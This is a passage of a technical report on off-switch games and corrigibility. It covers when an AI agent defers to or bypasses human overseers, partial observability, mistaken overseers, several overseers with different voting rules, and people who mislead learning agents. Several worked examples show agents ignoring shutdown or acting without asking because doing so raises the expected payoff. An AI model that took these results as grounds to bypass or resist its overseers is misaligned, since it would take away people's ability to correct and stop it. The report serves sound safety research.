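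Carey objects that an agent can pass the check with a badly broken model. Suppose the human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the agent's model treats the two as a single action. The agent predicts every order perfectly, so it passes. Once it starts acting for itself, it performs the bad action whenever it decides on that single action. If the good action was "shut down", the agent ignores the human's shutdown orders from then on.

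The overseer who repeats her mistake poses a similar problem, because the agent expects approvals and gets them. A short trial can also miss errors that occur only in unusual situations. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, studies learning with a limited number of questions when feedback is misleading in only some contexts. If such contexts make up 1 percent of rounds, a ten-round trial has about a 90 percent chance of including none.

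### Can the agent learn how its overseer errs?

Knowing exactly how a human is irrational lets the agent learn from her despite her errors, but it doesn't restore deference. An overseer who always gave the opposite of the right answer would be as informative as a perfect one to an agent that knew she did this. Yet the agent would do the opposite of what she said, and would bypass her if her answer were binding.

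The agent doesn't need to know her exact pattern of errors in advance, but its model must include the right pattern. Suppose that it gives a 10 percent chance to the possibility that the overseer repeats one answer, and a 90 percent chance to independent errors. If she keeps approving whether or not it asks, p changes as follows:

| Approvals in a row | p if the agent assumes independence | p with a 10% chance of repetition | Correct p |
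|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.9993 | 0.965 | 0.857 |
| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.930 | 0.857 |
| 15 | above 0.99999 | 0.893 | 0.857 |

An overseer with independent errors would probably have refused a good action at least once in fifteen rounds, so a perfect run of approvals suggests that she is repeating herself. From the thirteenth approval onwards, p is below 0.91, and the agent would no longer act if a bad outcome meant a loss of 100. But it would have acted after five approvals, and if it had stopped asking then, it would not have received the later ones.

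An agent can't always tell from an overseer's behaviour how she errs. If she approves an action 20 percent of the time, the action may be bad and her error rate 20 percent, or the action may be good and her error rate 80 percent. The agent can't tell which, however often it asks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's 2018 theorems on this problem as showing that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that prefers simple explanations and uses one stream of behaviour to infer both a person's goals and her way of choosing. The learner needs some assumption about her that the data can't supply.

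Researchers have tried to improve the assumptions about human behaviour, for example by modelling people who overvalue the near future or dislike risk. Skalse and Abate report that in experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Even so, they doubt that anyone will produce a fully correct model of human behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains, because building one would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science.

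*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2023 proof that, when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the agent's model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward it infers. The more hopeful result about demonstrators covers only errors where some nearby reward still explains everything the person does. The risk therefore depends on which kind of error people make, and an overseer who repeats her mistakes doesn't fit the hopeful case.

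Designers may not notice an assumption if it is common enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on modelling human feedback assumed that the way a person chooses is fixed, although she may be learning too. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether she has a utility function at all. If some of her values can't be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true function for the agent to find. Assistance games allow the agent to be unsure which utility function she has, but not whether she has one.

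An agent can also fail to respond to its overseer when the right goal *is* among its hypotheses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. She wants a shape that needs both new blocks at the side. The robot thinks she probably wants an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. It interprets her moves as if she were working alone and ignoring its presence.

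If she places her block at the side, the robot reasons that someone building her shape would always do this, and someone building an L would do it half the time. The probability it assigns to her shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, this is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes an L. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants an L and puts its block at the side, so she gets an L either way. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help the robot, because the side move is perfectly rational for both goals.

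Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the problem disappears if the robot treats her moves as deliberate signals. A person who wanted an L and knew how the robot reasons would place her block on top, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the other shape, whatever it believed before. The proof applies to a class of games in which she can signal any goal without losing value, and it holds in the limit where both players are fully rational. Others have worried that this kind of robot depends more on whether the person means to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what she does, however accurate its model is, and this gives her more control over the result.

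That is a good answer for a person who is trying to correct the robot. But someone who wants an L and isn't thinking about signalling will place her block at the side half the time. When she does, the robot will take it as proof that she wants the other shape and build the wrong thing, even if it was almost sure of the L beforehand.

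## What happens when the human and the agent know different things?

An overseer who reasons correctly from her evidence can still stop a good action if the agent has seen something she hasn't. This can't happen in the original off-switch game, where she knows what the action is worth and the agent knows nothing that she doesn't. That assumption is hard to justify for an agent that has read a whole codebase before proposing a change.

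*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues, drops the assumption but keeps a rational overseer, a shared payoff and free questions. Chance picks a state of the world, S, with probabilities that both players know. The human then receives a private observation, O_H, and the agent a private observation, O_A, each of which may reveal something about the state. Their moves are the same as in the original game. Both receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. In the examples below, u_o is zero.

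A policy assigns a move to each observation a player might receive. An optimal policy pair consists of one policy for each player, chosen together to maximize their expected shared payoff, as if the human and the agent had agreed on a plan beforehand. The question is whether the agent always defers under such a plan.

### The File Deletion Game

A human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works properly on only one version. It is equally likely to be legacy code, for 1.0, or modern code, for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Modern code crashes a 1.0 machine, while legacy code on a 2.0 machine merely fails to delete the files. Running the code has these payoffs:

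| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always defers. On version 1.0 the human faces +3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she switches the agent off. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she lets it proceed. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, while she answers as before. The code now also runs in the top left cell, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal policy pair. If the two could share everything they know, they would also avoid the −1, and the expected payoff would be 2.

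A perfectly rational human would choose this agent in advance, even though it sometimes bypasses her, because deferring to her is its worst option when it has legacy code. Running the code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, and shutting off is worth 0. Deferring is worth (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5, because she stops the code on the version where it works and allows it on the version where it fails. She can't see whether she has been offered modern or legacy code, so she gives the answers that are right for modern code, which are exactly wrong for legacy code.

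### When one player knows everything relevant

Always deferring is not optimal here because each player knows something relevant that the other doesn't. If only one of them did, that player could make the decision alone. Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they add no information about the state to what the other player's observations provide. For the agent, this means O_A is independent of S given O_H. They prove that if the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers, and if the human's are redundant, there is one in which the agent never defers.

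The reasoning is simplest when the human can work out exactly what the agent has seen. For any optimal policy pair, she can then always tell whether the action would go ahead, and make the same decision herself. An agent that always defers to her therefore gets the same payoff. If the agent's observation is instead a noisy version of hers, she can't always predict what it would have done. But the noise has nothing to do with the state, so letting the decision depend on it can't improve the payoff.

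The original theorem follows as a special case in which the state is U, the action's worth to the human. She observes U, and the agent observes nothing she doesn't know, so its observations are redundant and it can always defer. The strict preference for deferring when U could be positive or negative also carries over.

The result on redundant observations is more general than the original theorem because it allows the human to be quite unsure of U, the value of the action, as long as the agent has no relevant information that she lacks. But the result guarantees only that always deferring is among the best policies, because an agent that has seen everything she has seen can do equally well by deciding for itself.

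The result also applies case by case. If the agent can tell from an observation that the human knows exactly what it has seen, it can defer to her in that case, even if it should bypass her in others. For example, a coding agent could defer on any change where it knows that she has read the same files and test results.

### A mistaken overseer or an uninformed one?

Some of the overseer's mistakes in earlier sections could also come from missing information. This report's own calculation uses the running example, where the action is worth +10 or −10. Suppose the overseer is perfectly rational but sees only a signal of the action's worth that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Her best choice is to follow the signal, so to an observer she looks like someone who errs one time in ten.

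Now suppose the agent finds independent evidence that raises its probability that the action is good to 0.95. If it keeps the evidence to itself, it bypasses her as before, since acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5. If it shows her the evidence first, even a bad signal leaves her thinking the action is probably good, so she lets it proceed. Deferring is then also worth 9, and the agent no longer has a reason to bypass her.

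A confident agent's reason to bypass a fallible overseer can disappear once it tells her what it knows. But this works only if her errors come from missing information. Showing her the evidence won't help if she misreads it or presses the wrong button.

### Why better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that the agent can defer less as the human learns more, even though it can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. In their variant of the File Deletion Game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B. Again, only the agent sees the type of code.

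| Her version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she switches the agent off. If it is 2, she lets it proceed. In the optimal pair the agent always defers, and the payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full version number, the agent in the new optimal pair runs code A without asking and defers only on code B. She stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on 1.1 and 2.0. The payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, but the agent asks half as often.

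The agent stops asking about code A because the human's answer on version 1.1 has changed. When she couldn't tell 1.0 from 1.1, she stopped the code on both. With code A, this gave up a gain of 1 and avoided a loss of 2, so deferring was better than running it. Once she can tell them apart, she allows code on 1.1, because code B gains 3 there. Her answers are now wrong for code A on both versions, since she blocks its gain on 1.0 and allows its loss on 1.1.

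The better informed human would benefit even if the agent kept asking every time. The payoff would then be 7/6, more than the original 1 but less than 4/3.

Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, though it sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and the agent sees how many.

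| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

The best plan is for the agent to fix the code unasked when there are many bugs and to defer otherwise. When it defers, a novice says yes and an expert says no, so the agent goes ahead in every case with a gain and in none with a loss. The payoff of this plan is 11/6.

Now suppose the agent can't distinguish "some" from "many". Deferring in both cases would avoid the expert's loss of 1 but give up her gain of 2, so the agent acts without asking in both and defers only when there are few bugs. The payoff falls to 5/3, and the agent defers in one of the three cases instead of two.

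According to Garber and colleagues, new information lets the two players pick out sets of states that they couldn't before. They then choose the best set in which to take the action, and doing so may require the agent to defer more or less than before.

The payoff is more predictable, because extra information for either player never lowers it in optimal play. This is the counterpart of Good's theorem on free evidence for two players who share a payoff, and it follows from a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya. A designer who restricts what an agent can see, hoping to make it defer, can therefore expect no gain in payoff and, as the examples show, may get less deference too. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in the real world.

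### Deferring as a signal

A human who knows the agent's policy can learn something from being asked. In the File Deletion Game, the agent asks only about modern code, so the human can infer from the question that the code is modern. She would give the same answers without that inference.

In another of the paper's examples, the hint changes the human's decision. She and the agent each see a private number, 1 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. The action is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. If the agent always defers, she can't tell from her own number whether the two match. The action is worth 0.5 on average whichever number she has, so she always allows it.

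In one of the two optimal pairs, the agent acts without asking when it sees a 1 and asks the human when it sees a 2. When it asks, she therefore knows that its number is 2. She allows the action if her number is 1 and stops it if her number is 2, and the payoff rises to 0.75. If the agent always asked, she would learn nothing about its number from being asked.

Suppose instead that someone who could see both numbers told the human only whether they matched, and told the agent nothing. Each player would know less about the individual numbers, but the human could make the right decision every time, so the agent would always defer and the payoff would be 1.

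To benefit from such signals, the human has to know the agent's policy and take its choice into account, which many people may not do. Finding the best pair of policies is also difficult. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A real human and agent may never find the policies these results describe.

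### What if the agent can talk?

If the agent bypasses the human partly to convey information, letting it send messages might seem to make bypassing unnecessary. Garber and colleagues add one round of messages before anyone acts, with no penalty for sending them. A larger set of possible messages can't lower the optimal payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones.

If the agent has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, it can tell the human exactly what it has seen. Its observations then become redundant, and there is an optimal pair in which it always defers. In the File Deletion Game, two messages are enough. The agent says "legacy" or "modern" and defers, and she decides with full information for a payoff of 2. But if she can also tell the agent everything, never deferring is just as good. In this game, she can tell the agent her version and let it decide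 alone, for the same payoff.

An agent that can send too few messages to report everything it sees may defer less than it would if it could send none. In the paper's example, the agent sees x, y or z, and the human independently sees 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/4. Each entry below is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of the agent's observation. The expected payoff is therefore the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

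| She sees | Agent sees x | Agent sees y | Agent sees z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The published table has 1 where this one has 1.5. With 1, an agent that has two messages can reach the highest payoff while always deferring, so the example doesn't quite prove the point. The 1.5 is this reference's own correction, and the payoffs below use it.

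| Possible messages | Best policy for the agent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one, which tells her nothing | always defers | 7.5 |
| two | says whether it saw x or y and defers; acts unasked on z | 9.875 |
| three | says what it saw and always defers | 10.375 |

With no useful message, the human allows the action only when she sees 4. With two messages, the agent uses them to distinguish x from y, because these require opposite answers when she sees 1 or 2. This leaves no message for z. If the agent gave y and z the same message and always deferred, the payoff would be 9.75. Acting on z without asking gives a slightly higher payoff, because her answers can then be exactly right for x and y.

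We can make the probability of z as close to 1 as we like if we rescale the payoffs to keep the same entries. A second message can therefore turn an agent that always defers into one that almost never does, and a third can turn it back. An agent that gives its overseer a short summary before it asks might thus defer less than one that tells her nothing, even though it would always defer if it could tell her everything.

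Messages from the human can also affect deference. In another example, the agent can make one of five observations. If the human can't send a message, the agent defers after only one of them. If she can send one of two messages, the agent also defers after two of the other observations, in each case when it receives a particular message.

All these results assume that the agent does not interfere with the human's observations. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes do so, even when the human plays optimally.

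### Why bypassing should still worry us

Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care whether an agent bypasses the human, even when doing so maximises a payoff she shares with it. First, it helps to understand when agents avoid shutdown, whether or not avoiding it is good. Second, the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human wants. It is the function that comes closest to describing what she acts to maximise, and many human preferences are too complex for such a function. An agent that bypasses her to increase the payoff may therefore damage something she cares about that the payoff leaves out.

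The second reason is stronger, but it partly gives up the assumption of a shared payoff. Even with a shared payoff, there is reason to worry, because the agent may be wrong about what it has seen. Suppose that in the File Deletion Game it mistakes one type of code for the other with probability *m*, without realising that it makes mistakes. The following figures are this reference's own. An agent that always defers still gets 1, because its opinion of the code plays no part in the decision. The agent that runs what it takes to be legacy code without asking gets 1.75 − 2*m*, which is better unless it misreads the code more than 37.5 percent of the time.

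That wide margin depends on the payoff for a crash being only −5. If it were −50, always deferring would still be worth 1, because she never lets code run on a 1.0 machine. Bypassing her would be worth 1.75 − 13.25*m*, and would become the worse policy once *m* passed about 5.7 percent. Always deferring prevents crashes in this game without anyone needing to know how often the agent misreads code. I think this is the best reason to accept the lower payoff, at least when mistakes do serious harm and nobody has measured how often the agent makes them.

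### What would repeated rounds add?

Garber and colleagues model only one round, and they name a sequential version as especially interesting future work. Over several rounds, each choice to ask or act can reveal private information that the other player uses later.

An extension of the File Deletion Game, made for this reference, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the human keeps the same computer but the agent has a new piece of code in each round. Switching the agent off stops it for one round only, and the agent can see whether any code it ran has worked. In the first round, the best plan is the same as before, with a payoff of 7/4. By the end of that round, the agent knows her version. It learns this from the result if it ran legacy code, or from her answer if it asked about modern code, since she says yes only on 2.0.

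From the second round on, the agent knows both the version and the code, so it no longer needs the human's observations. It can average 2 per round without asking her again. It could do equally well by asking only about code that works, but she would then approve every request, so her approval would add nothing.

The agent ends up better informed because her private fact stays the same while the agent's changes every round. If the code stayed the same and her computer changed, she would learn the type of code in the first round, and the agent could always defer to her after that. An assistant that makes new proposals to a person with stable preferences is more like the first case. So even when both sides have private information, the agent can still eventually learn what she knows, as in the problem of fully updated deference.

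The closest published model to a repeated version seems to be the one by Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*. The human privately knows how much she values each outcome, and the agent privately knows whether its proposal is sound. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this, and gives the hazard a probability of 0.3. By her values, the grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects

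0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

The robot can go ahead or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. Without knowing which it will choose, the human decides at the same moment whether to trust it or step in if asked. She would step in only if she thought the probability of the hazard was above 430/1270, or about 0.34. Her estimate is lower, so she decides to trust the robot. The robot anticipates this and doesn't ask, because asking would change nothing. It carries out the grasp even though it knows about the bracket. Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, it can't drop the proposal by itself.

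They could avoid this harm if both understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is hazardous. A question would then be a reason to stop it. Asking would be worthwhile if the robot gave a probability above 100/840, or about 0.12, to the operator having values that would make her want to stop. In the example it gives this a probability of 0.5, and the expected gain over never asking is

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

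In later rounds, the operator can learn from the outcomes she sees and from whether the robot has asked. In this example, by this reference's calculation, seeing one outcome of a hazardous grasp is enough to make her step in if asked next time. Even the mildest outcome, a normal pick with some instability later, raises her probability of a hazard from 0.3 to 0.46. But the first grasp has an expected loss of 840 by her values.

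A question in the first round comes too late to prevent that grasp, because she has already decided to trust the robot. But if damage took several rounds to become visible, the robot might still give up 100 to ask a question it knew she would disregard at first, because she would treat it as a warning in the next round. After subtracting the 100, being able to stop the second grasp would be worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average.

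Tong describes the analysis of several rounds as partial. A shutdown lasts for one round, and the robot's actions don't change the physical situation in later rounds, so the robot never has a reason to resist shutdown to protect its future. Tong builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the situation does change but, by Tong's account, both sides have full information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines a game with many rounds, private observations and permanent shutdown. However, the agent in that game gets a separate reward for deferring, which outweighs its reward for the task, so we can't tell from this model whether a shared payoff alone would give it a reason to defer.

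Permanent shutdown would also change what the agent can learn from the human's answers. Suppose that pressing the switch in the repeated File Deletion Game now ends all later rounds, while the agent can still choose to do nothing for a round. On a 1.0 machine, an agent that knows the version gains 3 from legacy code in half the rounds and does nothing in the others, an average of 1.5 per round. If the agent asks about modern code in the first round and four more rounds remain, the human would give up 6 by pressing the switch but lose only 5 if the machine crashed. She would therefore approve modern code on both versions, and the agent would have to learn the version from the crash instead of her answer. Letting her answer "wait" would solve this problem, as it did in the earlier game with a hundred rounds.

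## What happens when several people hold the switch?

The models so far give the switch to one person, but a working agent usually answers to several. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, lists four parties whose interests may conflict: the developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, its operator and its end user.

No published off-switch game seems to have more than one human overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left a second human to future work, and Tong's 2026 game still has one human and one agent. Agrawal and colleagues study several agents under a single overseer and also leave several overseers to future work. The calculations below about groups of overseers are original to this report unless a source is named. They draw on voting theory and on research about agents that serve several people.

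### Three rules for one switch

Suppose the overseers all share the agent's payoff. In the running example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Each overseer judges it separately and errs 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. The group needs a rule for combining its votes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) considers two extremes, one where every overseer must agree to a shutdown and one where any single overseer can order it. Majority voting lies between them.

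Deferring to the group is worth 6 times the probability that it allows a good action, minus 4 times the probability that it allows a bad one:

| Rule | One overseer | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| the majority decides | 4.00 | 4.96 | 5.42 |
| any one can stop the action | 4.00 | 3.04 | 1.96 |
| all must press to stop it | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.31 |

Acting without asking is worth 2. The agent would defer to any one of the five overseers alone, but when all five are present and each can stop the action, deferring is worth slightly less than 2, so the agent bypasses them.

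The top row illustrates Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows. Three overseers are right 89.6 percent of the time, and five are right 94.2 percent of the time. A very large group would be worth nearly 6, the value of a perfect overseer.

When any one overseer can stop the action, a good action goes ahead only if nobody misjudges it. That happens 51 percent of the time with three overseers and 33 percent with five. Bad actions almost never get through, but the group blocks so many good ones that a refusal is only weak evidence that the action was bad. *ARCHES* raises a similar concern, that stakeholders who share control of a system might shut it down so often that it isn't worth sharing.

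The rule also changes how confident the agent can be before it stops deferring. With three overseers, it prefers deferring to both alternatives while *p*, its probability that the action is good, lies in these ranges:

- between 0.10 and 0.90 if the majority decides
- between 0.02 and 0.67 if any one can stop the action
- between 0.33 and 0.98 if all must press.

A confident agent has the most reason to bypass the rule that gives people the most chances to stop an action.

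Letting any one overseer stop the action can still be the best rule when mistakes do more harm. If a bad outcome loses 100 instead of 10, deferring to three overseers is worth 2.75 when any one can stop the action and 1.22 when the majority decides. If all three must press the switch, deferring is worth −13.57, and the agent would rather shut itself off.

If every overseer must press the switch to stop an action, any one of them can let it through. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each member of a group can take a step alone, the group takes it too often, even when everyone means well, because only one person has to overestimate the step's value. In the running example, a bad action gets through 49 percent of the time with three overseers and 67 percent with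 five.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing AI agents, calls the same two rules "all-of" and "any-of" authority. Under all-of authority, a purchase might need the requester, a manager and the finance department to agree. *SARC* treats silently defaulting to any-of authority as unsafe, because the agent will carry out actions that some of the relevant people never authorised.

The agent's choice also depends on whether it can see the individual votes. Suppose any one of three overseers can stop the action, and one does. If the agent learns only that the group stopped the action, *p* falls to 0.42, and it has a reason to accept the decision. If it sees that the other two approved, *p* rises to 0.86, and it expects to gain 7.14 by going ahead. *ARCHES* gives another reason to keep a committee's discussions private. A member who suspects the system is misaligned may hesitate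 to propose a shutdown if the others might reject the proposal and the system might then make shutdown harder.

### Errors that the overseers share

Overseers who have the same training, or read the same misleading summary, will often make the same mistake. Suppose that with probability *r* they all give one shared answer, which is right 80 percent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The shared answer is worth 4 under any rule, so as *r* increases, the value of deferring moves from the figure in the table towards 4.

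Shared errors therefore make majority voting worse. With *r* = 0.5, a majority of five is worth 4.71 instead of 5.42, and no majority, however large, can be worth more than 5. But shared errors improve the rule that lets any one overseer stop the action, because fewer separate mistakes can block a good action. With five overseers, the value of that rule rises from 1.96 to 2.98. Even *r* = 0.02 lifts it just above 2, which is enough for the agent to defer again.

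But the agent responds to the value of *r* in its own model. If it wrongly assumes independence, it will bypass five overseers even though deferring to them is actually worth 2.98.

### When a vote matters only if it decides

These figures assume that each overseer votes as if she were deciding alone. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) why a rational juror might not do this. Under a unanimity rule, her vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict, so she should vote as if they all had. Their votes would then be evidence of guilt, which may outweigh her own doubts.

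The same reasoning applies when any one of three overseers can stop the action. Suppose one of them thinks the action is bad. Her press changes the outcome only if the other two allow the action, which means they both think it is good if they vote as they judge. Two favourable judgements and one unfavourable one raise *p* to 0.86, so she should let the action proceed.

But if everyone reasons like this and nobody presses, an approval no longer tells her what the others think. With five overseers who all follow the same strategy, the result is an equilibrium in which each presses about 34 percent of the time when she judges the action bad:

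| Five overseers | Stop a good action | Allow a bad action | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one can stop it, honest votes | 67% | 0.03% | 1.96 |
| any one can stop it, strategic votes | 30% | 21% | 3.40 |
| the majority decides, honest votes | 6% | 6% | 5.42 |

Strategic voting again gives the agent a reason to defer, but it removes most of the protection against bad actions that the individual veto was meant to provide. The group now allows more bad actions and blocks more good ones than it would under majority voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved a similar result for juries. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant approaches zero under other voting rules but not under unanimity.

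Andrew McLennan's 1998 paper on the jury theorem has a more encouraging result for voters with common interests. He showed that the plan with the highest expected shared payoff is always an equilibrium. If one voter could gain by departing from it, everyone would gain, so it wouldn't have been the best plan. In the running example, the best plan under majority voting is for everyone to vote honestly. If any one of five overseers can stop the action, the best plan is to appoint one of them and have the other four never press, which is worth 4.

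McLennan's result means that extra overseers who share a goal need not do harm, since they can agree to stay out of the decision. But there are other equilibria, including the one worth 3.40, so the overseers have to coordinate on the best one, and the agent has to know that they have. If it thinks all five vote honestly, it will bypass them even though four have agreed never to press.

### Overseers who each know part of the story

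Several people may together know everything the agent knows, even if none of them does alone. We can add a second overseer to the File Deletion Game to see whether that is enough. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 of the operating system and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. All four combinations of code type and version are equally likely. The original overseer knows only the version. The second overseer has read the code, so she knows its type, as the agent does.

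With the original overseer alone, the agent ran legacy code without asking and deferred on modern code, for an expected payoff of 1.75. If it always defers to both overseers, the best they can achieve depends on how they decide:

| How the overseers decide | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| both must approve | 1.25 |
| either can approve | 1.75 |
| they share what they know and then decide | 2.00 |

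If both overseers must approve, their best plan is to run only modern code on version 2.0, but the agent does better by continuing to run legacy code without asking. If either can approve, the overseer who has read the code approves all legacy code, so the code the agent used to run by bypassing the overseers now runs with approval.

If the two overseers share what they know, the agent has a strict reason to defer on every kind of code. The pair then acts like one overseer who knows the version and everything the agent knows. This makes the agent's observations redundant, so the theorem in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* applies to the pair. If the agent has seen a test result that neither overseer has, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent has a reason to defer.

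The overseers have to exchange evidence, because exchanging conclusions may not be enough. In the earlier game, an action is worth 2 if two private numbers differ and −1 if they match. If two overseers each see one of the numbers, each estimates that the action is worth 0.5, whichever number she sees. They agree immediately, learn nothing from each other's estimates and always allow the action. If they told each other their numbers, they would allow it only when the numbers differ, and the expected payoff would double to 1.

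*ARCHES* cites theorems by Robert Aumann and Scott Aaronson about agreement between people with the same starting beliefs. Aumann showed that if two such people know each other's estimates, and know that they know them, the estimates must be equal. Aaronson showed that a limited exchange of messages can bring their estimates close together. Neither theorem guarantees that the final estimate uses all the evidence, as the game with two numbers shows.

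Discussion can make the group's decision worse. *ARCHES* warns of groupthink, in which people's beliefs shift to match the prevailing view. If three overseers with independent judgements talk before deciding and all repeat the first speaker's view, the value of deferring to their majority falls from 4.96 to 4.

### When the overseers want different things

When a perfect overseer presses the off switch, the action is bad for her. If everyone shares the same payoff, it is bad for the others too, but if the overseers have different interests, it may not be.

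Suppose an agent serves two people, Ana and Ben, and acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person gains 10 from the agent's action with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses a fixed amount, independently of the other. Each knows their own payoff exactly and presses the off switch whenever they would lose.

| Decision | Each loss is 4 | Each loss is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| the agent acts without asking | 8.80 | −0.80 |
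| either can stop the action | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| Ana alone decides | 8.64 | 5.76 |
| both must press to stop it | 10.08 | 4.32 |

When the loss is 4, the agent bypasses Ana and Ben if either can stop the action, even though neither makes mistakes. After a press, the action is still worth 2.5 to the pair on average, because one person's loss of 4 usually comes with the other's gain of 10. The agent would defer if both had to press, since they both press only when the total is negative. When the loss is 16, one person's loss outweighs the other's gain, so the best rule lets either of them stop the action. No rule based on votes alone is best in both cases, because a vote shows who gains and who loses but not by how much.

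To an agent that cares about the sum, a perfectly rational Ana looks like an overseer who sometimes makes mistakes. When each loss is 4, she stops good actions only when the total is 6 and never when it is 20. Because of this, the formula of Wängberg and colleagues undervalues deferring to her, giving 7.20 instead of 8.64.

The best rule also depends on how the agent combines people's payoffs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to one robot and several humans. The robot maximises a social welfare function, which turns everyone's payoffs into one number, such as their sum or the lowest payoff. If the agent maximises the lowest payoff, letting either person stop the action works perfectly, because someone presses the switch exactly when the lowest payoff is negative. Theorem 1 then holds, with the two people acting as one perfect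 overseer.

Someone still has to choose the welfare function, and an agent can't settle that by observing people more closely. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes whose interests take precedence as partly a governance choice. The review also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions.

A person with a veto can also use it as a threat. *ARCHES* points out that if a society depended on an AI system, someone who could shut it down would have considerable power over everyone else. It therefore recommends that only secure and trustworthy institutions have such access, and that the access be revocable. But if the agent decides when to revoke access, a person could lose the switch just when the agent disagrees with her.

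### Can the agent get honest answers?

Ana and Ben could tell the agent how much they would gain or lose, and the agent could add up the numbers. But if Ana gains 10 and Ben loses 4, he can stop the action by claiming that he loses 11. People who share one payoff with the agent have no reason to mislead it in this way.

A follow-up with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows how someone can mislead an agent that learns from demonstrations. The agent looks for a policy whose features match the average of what everyone demonstrated, so a strategic person exaggerates her likes or dislikes. Suppose an agent sets a room's temperature to the average of two requests. Ana wants 20 degrees and Ben wants 24, so honest requests give 22. If Ben asks for 28, he gets the 24 he wants. The follow-up proves that a person can compute the best misleading demonstration efficiently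 for a widely used class of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. It also cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that pranksters taught to post racist comments within a day, partly by giving it extreme examples.

This is hard to prevent because of Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting, which Fickinger and colleagues apply to agents that learn from several people. They call a procedure straightforward if everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. When people care little about the direct effects of their own demonstrations, the only straightforward deterministic procedures either allow just two outcomes or let one person choose the outcome.

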